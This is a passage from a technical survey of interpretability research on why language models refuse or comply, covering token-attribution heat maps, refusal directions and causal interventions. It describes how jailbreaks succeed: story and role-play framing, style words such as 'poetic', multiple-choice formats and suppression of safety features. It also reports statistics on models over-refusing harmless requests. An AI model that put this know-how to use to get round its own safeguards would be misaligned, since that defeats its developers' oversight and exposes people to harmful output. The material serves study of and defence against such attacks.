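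Like PLRP's trigger tokens, their scores come from a direction in the model's activations, but they measured each word's effect by changing the prompt and rerunning the model. To find the direction, they added either a harmful word, such as "bomb", or a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden", to the end of many prompts. They then averaged the difference between the two versions' activations just before the model began its reply. A word scores high if deleting it moves the activation far along this direction.

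Zhang and colleagues also scored the whole vocabulary on Qwen3.5-4B by adding each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts and averaging the resulting shifts. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. "Bomb" scored higher than 97 per cent of words on these prompts, which the model tended to refuse anyway, but higher than only 70 per cent on prompts that it almost always answered. A word's rank therefore depends on the prompts used.

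The researchers made similar lists for the other models and used them to choose which words to replace. Replacing the highest-scoring word in a harmless prompt with the lowest-scoring suitable synonym lowered refusal by 5 to 29 points, while replacing an unimportant word lowered it by 1 to 5 points. The lists were less useful for choosing the synonym. A random harmless synonym lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by only a further 2 to 8 points.

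A word's average effect was also a poor guide to its effect in a particular prompt. When one word replaced another, the difference between their list scores had almost no correlation with the change in refusal (−0.05 to 0.16 across models). The shift that the replacement caused in the actual prompt correlated more strongly with that change (0.31 to 0.80). This is a reason to score words in context, as LRP does, instead of relying on a fixed list of triggers.

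### When the trigger is also the topic

Replacing a word with a synonym helps separate the effect of the word from that of its topic, because the request should keep the same meaning. This is harder with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that the highest-scoring word in such a request was usually the one that named the harm. Any synonym for "bomb", for example, also has a harmful association. For a quarter of the harmful prompts, no synonym preserved the meaning without such an association.

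Refusal of harmful prompts fell by 8 to 23 points where a replacement word could be found. The harmfulness of the responses, as scored by an automatic judge, rose by at most 0.04. The replacements may have made the requests themselves slightly milder, leading to milder answers. Two language models checked that the meaning stayed the same, but no people did.

Zhang and colleagues also inserted unrelated harmful words into 321 harmful prompts. Qwen3.5-4B refused the original prompts 39 per cent of the time on average, and adding a harmful word at the end raised this by 30 percentage points. In most of these prompts, the model could pick out the inserted word when asked in a separate chat, and for those the increase was 33 points. This seems to show that a word can cause a refusal even when the model can tell that it doesn't belong.

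Another of their experiments makes this interpretation less convincing. They added the ten words that had scored highest on readily answered prompts to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. Refusal rose by 37 points more than it did with neutral words of similar length. But in 98.6 per cent of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, so the word had apparently changed how the model interpreted the request. The comparison with neutral words shows that not just any added word has this effect, but it doesn't separate the effect of a harmful word from that of the harmful topic it introduces.

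The replacement experiments with harmless prompts are therefore better evidence that wording alone affects refusal. Analysts could check LRP scores in the same way.

### Harmless wording that becomes a trigger

A phrase that looks irrelevant can cause a refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models learn to refuse requests containing some harmless phrases because those phrases appeared in harmful requests during safety training. If a training example asks for help with a fake testimonial video, the model may learn to associate refusal with "create a video" or "can you help me" as well as with the deception.

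Xue and colleagues tested this without using attribution. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful parts of training requests and keep the rest, which they call refusal triggers. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving the documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger in three steps, moving further from the original wording each time. The table shows the percentage that two models refused before and after safety training in which refusal examples had 20 per cent of the weight and harmless examples had the rest.

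| Version of the harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful request | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Light paraphrase | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Some details removed | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| General version | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

The Llama 3 model, from which another developer had removed most refusals, gives the clearer result. Before training it refused almost none of the versions, and afterwards it refused the closest ones most often. The Llama 2 model already refused the closest versions more often before training, so some of its pattern may come from how the requests were written. After training, Llama 3 refused even the most general version 45 per cent of the time, which suggests that much of the over-refusal didn't depend on specific phrases.

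As a more direct test, Xue and colleagues also changed the training data, replacing about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. The Llama 3 model's refusal rate fell from 96 to 1 per cent on mathematics word problems and from nearly 100 to 59 per cent on harmless prompts from a difficult over-refusal test. The success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent. Mathematics problems share little wording with harmful requests, so the new examples probably did more than cancel the effect of particular phrases. They may have helped the model learn what separates a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject.

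These results suggest that a phrase like "create a video" can make the trained model refuse, even though it may have nothing to do with why a training request was harmful. If LRP gives the phrase high relevance in a harmless request, an analyst shouldn't dismiss the score just because the phrase looks innocent.

### Benign framing and compliance

Analysts can also study why a model helped with a request it should have refused. *Hidden in the Request* (August 2026) uses LRP to argue that models asked for direct help give more weight to benign framing than to ethically relevant words. Relevance scores alone would not show that this weighting caused the models to comply.

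Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It?*, examined a similar question by rewriting prompts. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, on requests for help with scientific misconduct, such as leaving out facts that readers need. The models recognised 91 per cent of the least explicit requests as misconduct when asked directly, but refused only 33 per cent of them when given the requests without that question.

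This gap shows that the requests contained enough information to identify the misconduct, but not that the models noticed it and helped anyway. Meguimtsop and Acuna asked for the judgement and the task in separate chats, and they acknowledge that a model might recognise misconduct only when asked about it.

The researchers then looked for features of the requests that correlated with refusal rates. Requests framed as improving a document had a refusal rate 7 points lower than those with an openly misleading goal, after controlling for the type of misconduct and how explicit it was. To test whether such features caused the difference, they had a model rewrite requests to change one feature at a time, and kept only the rewrites that left the other important features unchanged.

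| Change to the request | Refusal before (%) | Refusal after (%) | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the action is acceptable | 52 | 88 | 32 |
| State the facts that the output would hide | 49 | 65 | 32 |
| State the user's personal motive | 55 | 63 | 39 |
| Replace a misleading goal with improving the document | 44 | 41 | 13 |

The last row is the closest test of benign framing. Refusal fell by only 3 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of almost 10 points to a rise of almost 6. With 13 prompts, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. It does show why a correlation isn't enough to establish that the framing reduces refusals, since requests to improve a document may also differ in other ways that make models more willing to help.

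The largest change is harder to interpret. A model asked to write a misleading methods section must write it or refuse, but it can answer no when asked whether the section would be acceptable. The judges looked for refusal or meaningful help with misconduct, so they would presumably count that answer as a refusal. Much of the 36-point rise may therefore come from changing the task to a question rather than from greater attention to the ethical problem.

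Stating the hidden facts is a better test of whether ethically relevant words matter. Doing so raised refusal by 16 points with the task unchanged, so the models did respond to such information when it was explicit. A heat map of the original request couldn't have shown this, because LRP can assign relevance only to tokens in the prompt, and an important reason for compliance was that the facts were missing.

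A short system prompt asking the models to assess each request for misconduct before responding had an even larger effect, raising refusal of the least explicit requests from 33 to 76 per cent. Refusal of legitimate requests across the whole benchmark rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Researchers could use such changes to test LRP explanations. If models comply because ethically relevant words have too little influence, the relevance of those words to refusal should rise when the instruction makes the model refuse.

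Zhang and colleagues also tested framing by adding single words to prompts. Words that people might expect to reduce refusals, on themes such as education, professional use and fiction, didn't do so reliably, but words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", did. Compared with neutral words, the ten words with the lowest scores reduced refusal of harmful prompts by 19 points and of harmless ones by 30. The experiment shows that intuition is a poor guide to which words encourage compliance. It doesn't show that detailed stories about a legitimate purpose are ineffective, because a single added word is a much weaker form of framing.

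### Weakening words in jailbreaks

Some methods use token scores to defend against jailbreaks. *Token Highlighter*, an older example, was developed for models of the Llama 2 and Vicuna generation. It estimates how likely a model is to answer a request using affirmation loss, which falls as an agreeable reply becomes more likely. It then uses the gradient of this loss for each token in the user's request to flag tokens, and shrinks the embeddings of those it flags.

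A large gradient doesn't necessarily mean that shrinking a token will have a large effect. If the software multiplies the embedding $x_i$ by a number $\beta$ slightly below 1, the change in the loss $L$ is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -(1-\beta)\, x_i^\top \nabla_{x_i} L$$

The effect of shrinking a token's embedding depends on gradient times input. Suppose a token has the embedding (2, 0) and the gradient (0, 5). The two are at right angles, so shrinking the embedding has no effect in this approximation. If a second token has the same embedding but a gradient of (−1, 0), multiplying its embedding by 0.9 would raise the loss by about 0.2 and make the model less willing to answer. Ranking tokens by the size of the gradient would wrongly put the first token ahead of the second. It would also ignore the sign of the effect, so it could flag a word that was making the model less willing to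 help.

Such a defence may work without identifying the words that got past the model's safety training. For example, shrinking the embedding of "bomb" could stop a harmful answer just by making the user's request unclear to the model.

ConceptX has the same problem, although it works differently. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, score only content words, such as nouns and verbs. They remove many combinations of these words, or replace them with neutral words or antonyms, and let the model respond to each version. The score of a word $c$ is

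$$\phi(c) = \text{average similarity with } c - \text{average similarity without } c$$

Similarity measures how close each new response is in meaning to a target, usually the original response. If the average similarity is 0.8 when a word is present and 0.3 when it is absent, the word scores 0.5.

Amara and colleagues tested whether these scores could help defend Mistral-7B-Instruct against 1,113 short jailbreak prompts. They removed the highest-scoring word from each prompt and used an automatic judge to classify the new response as safe or unsafe.

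| Defence | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| Remove a random token | 38.3 |
| Remove the top token from TokenSHAP | 31.2 |
| Remove the top word from ConceptX, with the original response as target | 24.2 |
| Remove the top word from ConceptX, with "harmful" as target | 31.5 |
| Remove the word chosen by GPT-4o mini | 23.3 |
| Remind the model to behave responsibly | 22.3 |

The ConceptX rows show the best result for each target. TokenSHAP is a similar method that scores every token, including function words. With the original response as its target, ConceptX lowered the success rate by about 22 points, compared with 8 for removing a random token. This comparison favours ConceptX, because ConceptX always removes a content word, while a random token may be "the" or "of". Removing random content words would have been a fairer test.

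The choice of target explains part of the result. When a model complies, its response is mostly about the topic of the request, so removing the topic word greatly changes the response's meaning and gives the word a high score. The new response may be safe only because it is about something else. Neither the score nor the attack success rate distinguishes this from a refusal. ConceptX may separate topic from cause better when the original response is a refusal, since "I can't help with that" means much the same whatever the user asked.

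Using the word "harmful" as the target was meant to focus the scores on harm, but it worked no better than TokenSHAP. A response can be dangerous without being close in meaning to "harmful". For example, instructions for making a weapon might read like an ordinary recipe.

### What the methods can detect

The methods differ in what they can miss, so their scores may disagree even when each is correct on its own terms.

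| Method | What a high score reflects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | A large effect when one token is masked | Words that repeat the same information |
| SHAP | A large average effect as other tokens come and go | Whether a word matters only in combination |
| LRP from a refusal score | A large contribution to that score in one run | Missing information and effects on later parts of the reply |
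| ConceptX | A large effect on the meaning of the reply | Function words, and whether the model refused or changed the subject |
| Scoring along a refusal-related direction | A large shift in one internal signal | Influences on refusal outside that direction |

Rewriting prompts measures the behaviour directly and works on closed models, where outside researchers can't run LRP, but it doesn't give each token a score. A rewrite may also change several things at once. When Meguimtsop and Acuna turned instructions into questions, they couldn't attribute the effect to any single word.

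Omitting function words, which LRP can score, is a serious limitation for safety work. In a separate test on sentiment, Amara and colleagues found that TokenSHAP did better than ConceptX on Gemma-3-4B, which they attribute to words such as "not" and "without". Refusals can also depend on phrases containing such words. When Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases such as "what steps" and "without getting caught" from 57 prompts, refusal fell by 4 to 50 points, depending on the model. However, deleting "without getting caught" also removes part of the request, so the experiment doesn't separate wording from meaning.

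To explain why a jailbreak worked, an analyst can change the topic and the framing separately. If a story about a chemistry teacher gets a model to describe how to make a poison, the analyst could keep the story but ask about an equally dangerous explosive, then ask about the poison without the story. If the model helps with the explosive but refuses the plain request about the poison, the story was probably what made it comply. "Poison" may still have the highest score in the heat map, because it determined the answer's topic.

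## Checking token scores against causal experiments on refusal

Researchers can also change a model's activations and check whether it still refuses. These experiments test directions, positions and neurons rather than words, so they can't directly confirm a heat map. But they show where information about a request travels inside the model, which affects what counts as a fair test of a heat map.

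### From one refusal direction to several

Much of this work builds on the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified such a direction in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model, intervening along one such direction was enough to change whether the model refused. They read the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction, so the direction comes from positions that hold none of the user's words.

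Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several directions that control refusal, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They also found cones of such directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts controls refusal. They showed that two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. For example, if a later layer writes along direction B only when the activation along direction A is high, suppressing A stops that layer from writing along B.

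Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering hate speech, questions with missing information and other reasons to decline. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet strengthening any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, at similar rates. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals. At the strengths reported in most detail, the models refused nearly everything, so differences would be hard to see, but the researchers describe the same trade-off at weaker strengths.

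Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a different refusal direction at the template tokens after it. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. Token scores traced back from the harmfulness direction may also differ from those traced back from the refusal direction. In a jailbreak, the word that names the harm might score highest for harmfulness, while the framing might score highest for refusal.

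### Which internal changes would have restored refusal

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) study individual jailbreaks in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Their method, LOCA, takes a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered, then looks for the fewest internal changes that make the model refuse the jailbreak too. Each change sets one feature at one token position to its value in the refused prompt. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many features, most of which are inactive.

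To choose a change, LOCA predicts its effect:

$$d(i, v) = \big(\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\big)\,\big((h_{\text{refused}} - h_i) \cdot v\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those for the refused prompt, $h_i$ is the activation at position $i$, and $v$ is the feature's direction. If the gradient along $v$ is −0.5 and the change would move the activation by 2, LOCA predicts that $D$ will fall by 1. LOCA makes the change with the largest predicted fall in $D$, then reruns the model and recalculates every prediction.

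On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LOCA needed about six changes on average, while two earlier methods usually still failed after 20. Recalculating helped on Gemma 2, where a version that ranked all the changes once, at the start, did worse. A heat map is also a ranking made once, so after someone replaces its highest-scoring token, the second-highest may no longer be the most important one left.

Across 28,000 changes on the Llama model, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81, with larger errors in layer 3 than in later layers. This is encouraging, but LOCA makes only the changes predicted to matter most, so the correlation doesn't measure how many important changes it missed. The predictions also use ordinary gradients rather than LRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared LRP's coefficients with real interventions, but on sentences about who received an object, not on refusals.

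The position of the useful changes depended on the layer. In layer 3 of the Llama model, LOCA mostly selected tokens in the instruction. In layer 7, no position was clearly more common, and in layer 15 most of the selected tokens were template tokens after the instruction. The changes in layer 15 were almost all on punctuation. This partly repeats the finding about template tokens, because Kumar and Ahuja count them all as punctuation, but the changes also included full stops and brackets inside the instruction. Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern.

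In one role-play jailbreak, two changes in layer 11 were enough to make the model refuse. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at the template token "assistant", and the other weakened a feature for programming requests at a closing bracket and full stop in the user's message. In layer 3, LOCA needed five changes. The first was at the token "fabric", part of "fabricating", and Kumar and Ahuja take it as evidence that the model treated making up information as harmless. Their interpretation is weak because the feature responds to generic text without a clear pattern. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which Kumar and Ahuja couldn't explain.

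### A position inside the model is not a word

In a decoder-only model, attention can copy information from any earlier token into the position of a closing bracket. After a few layers, the vector there may represent the whole request, even though the bracket itself would not explain why the model complied.

Suppose a model refuses "How do I kill my neighbour?" with a refusal score of 6, and the score for the same question with "stop" is −4. An experimenter copies the activation at one position from the "stop" run into the "kill" run. The results might look like this:

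| Layer of the copied activation | Change at "kill" | Change at "neighbour" | Change at last template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle layer | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Final layer | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The top and bottom rows follow from the model's design. At the embeddings, the two prompts differ only at "kill". After the final layer, the model calculates the next token from the last position alone. All three rows describe the effect of the same word, although two of them show most of that effect at other positions.

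An analyst should therefore compare input scores with the effects of changing the words, and relevance at layer 15 with the effects of intervening there. If an input heat map highlights "kill" and an intervention at layer 15 points to the template, both results can be correct.

Another of Kumar and Ahuja's results supports this caution. To copy activations between prompts of different lengths, LOCA must match their tokens, and matching the instruction tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order. Information about the refused request seems to have been available at most of its token positions, so a successful change at one of them is poor evidence that the word there was special.

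### Do selection scores predict causal effects?

Eswar and colleagues tested seven ways of selecting rows of a model's weight matrices, one of which was to score them with AttnLRP. Before studying refusal, they checked whether each method could identify the rows a model needs for ordinary text. They zeroed either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring 30 per cent of rows and measured perplexity (lower is better). The table shows results for five of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Stability is the rank correlation between scores computed from 8 text samples and from 128.

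| Method | Stability | Perplexity without lowest-scoring rows | Perplexity without highest-scoring rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda (weights times activations) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| AttnLRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| AttnLRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

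The two most stable methods were the worst at finding rows that the model could do without, so a method can give nearly the same ranking every time and still be wrong about what matters.

Eswar and colleagues summarise each method by the difference between the two perplexities, which puts AttnLRP far ahead but overstates its lead. Guessing evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so every figure in the last column describes a model worse than guessing. The lowest-scoring rows give a more useful comparison, and there integrated gradients did better than AttnLRP.

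The earlier refusal result for hateful requests held across all five kinds of harm tested. Zeroing the rows chosen with AttnLRP produced refusal rates 46 to 77 percentage points higher than zeroing random rows in the same layers. For medical and legal requests, however, the edit zeroed a tenth of all rows and left the model unable to solve school mathematics problems. Selecting rows by average activation moved refusal rates in the wrong direction.

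These results are good evidence that AttnLRP's scores contain causal information about refusal, at least for large groups of rows. They don't show that each row's score is accurate, or that the model needed those rows to refuse, which Eswar and colleagues chose not to test. Integrated gradients did better than AttnLRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method did better in half of them.

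### Backup features and silent features

Different sets of rows can work partly because refusal has backup features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched two models for features that refusal depends on. In Llama-3.1-8B, their search first returned 110 features, 77 of which were inactive on the prompts in question. These inactive features still mattered, because some features in later layers stay inactive until an intervention suppresses earlier ones, and then take over.

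LRP gives no relevance to backup features that are inactive in the run it analyzes. Disabling only the active features may change little, because the backup features then produce the refusal.

A feature can also be inactive because something in the prompt is suppressing it. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found that jailbreaks increased the suppression of some safety-related features two- to fourfold and reduced their activation by up to 80 per cent. They conclude that jailbreaks may work partly by suppressing such features, not only by activating harmful ones.

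LRP can give almost no score to words that suppress a neuron. Suppose a neuron promotes refusal, and its input gets 5 from the word "poison" and −15 from a fictional setting. The sum is −10, which SiLU, the activation function in Llama models, turns into about −0.0005. Almost no relevance reaches the neuron, so neither "poison" nor the fictional setting gets a noticeable score through it. Without the fictional setting, the neuron's output would have been about 5. The setting may therefore be the reason the model complied, but the heat map would barely show it.

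### Different jailbreaks work differently

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict from the last prompt token whether an attempt would succeed. Accuracy on methods included in training was at least 70 per cent for all five models and above 80 per cent for three. It averaged below 70 per cent for most models, and often fell below chance, when the method had been left out of training.

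Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Another possible reason for the probes' poor transfer is that some attack methods succeeded far more often than others, so a probe could do well on familiar attacks just by identifying the method. But interventions guided by the probes changed how often the models complied, so the probes had captured something that affects behaviour. Either way, a heat map that correctly explains a role-play jailbreak is little help in understanding one that uses unusual spelling.

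Whether a model refuses may depend on words unrelated to the hazardous topic. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues gave two models questions about hazardous knowledge in open and multiple-choice formats. The models often refused the open questions but almost never the multiple-choice versions. On Llama-3.1-8B, activations for questions that the model usually refused had a similarity to the refusal direction of about 0.11 in the open format and about 0.035 in the multiple-choice format, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The hazardous words were the same in both formats, and the instruction about the answer format made the difference. The effect on the refusal direction was much weaker on Qwen3-8B.

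A heat map that compares "Sorry" with "Sure" would be a poor way to study this case, because the model's alternative to refusing was to answer with a letter such as "B".

### Checking one heat map

Suppose a model refuses the question "How do I kill a Python process and execute another?" and an analyst suspects that the violent-sounding verbs "kill" and "execute" caused the refusal. The following procedure tests that explanation.

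The analyst first chooses the score to explain, before looking at any heat map. Here the score is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", which is 6. It should separate refusals from answers on other prompts for the same model, and the analyst should record its exact formula. Eswar and colleagues, for example, define their refusal score with the highest logit in each word list in one place and with the average in another. The analyst also needs to read the full replies, because a refusal and a successful jailbreak can begin with the same word, as Kumar and Ahuja found in 102 of 1,018 cases on Llama.

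The analyst next scores the prompt with AttnLRP, CP-LRP and a method outside the LRP family. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a suitable method, which masks each token in turn and measures how the log-likelihood of the model's refusal changes, while keeping any written reasoning fixed. The paper discards the sign of the change, but the analyst should keep it. Suppose both LRP versions rank "kill" and "execute" highest, but masking gives both words low scores. The disagreement doesn't show which method is right, so the analyst tests every word that any of the three ranks near the top.

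The analyst then replaces those words with natural alternatives. Using several for each word, such as "stop", "end" and "close" for "kill", guards against one odd choice. Other replacements serve as controls: some change a low-scoring word picked at random, and others change a low-scoring word that belongs to the topic. The results might be:

| Replacement | Refusal score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | – |
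| kill → stop | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| execute → start | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| kill → stop and execute → start | −4.0 | 10.0 |
| another → a new one (random control) | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| process → program (topic control) | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Python → Java and process → program (control pair) | 5.3 | 0.7 |

Single replacements make the heat map look wrong, because neither verb has much effect alone. The pair shows why. Write $D$ for the drop after a replacement. The interaction between words $a$ and $b$ is

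$$I(a,b) = D(a,b) - D(a) - D(b)$$

For the two verbs this is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. A large positive value means the words are redundant, because either one is enough for a refusal. A negative value means the refusal depends on the combination, as with "kill" and "my neighbour" in the earlier example, where the value is −8. The control pair gives 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 if replacing "Python" alone lowers the score by 0.2. Testing every pair among the top five words takes ten more runs for each set of alternatives. If three words can each cause the refusal, replacing pairs will not reveal this, so it is worth replacing all the top words together as well.

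For a harmful request, the analyst should also replace the subject with an equally dangerous one. If the model still refuses, it was probably responding to the danger and not to the word for the original subject.

Finally, the analyst repeats both the scoring and the replacements on paraphrases written by someone who has not seen the heat map. Stable scores are not enough, since Eswar and colleagues' most stable rankings were among the least accurate. The paraphrases also provide enough words for a meaningful set of controls. With 19 comparable controls, an ordinary word would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest drop.

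The analyst should write down beforehand which results would count against the attribution. The clearest would be that replacing the top-scoring words, alone and together, lowers the refusal score no more than replacing the same number of control words. It would also count against the attribution if low-scoring words had larger effects than top-scoring ones, or if adding a word with a clearly positive score reduced refusal. If AttnLRP and CP-LRP disagree and the replacements support only one, the other's ranking fails for that prompt.

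Some failures undermine only part of the analysis. If the score falls but the model keeps refusing in different words, the explained score was a poor stand-in for refusal. If the replacements work on the original question but not on its paraphrases, the heat map may be accurate for that question, but the analyst can't conclude that "kill" triggers refusal in general.
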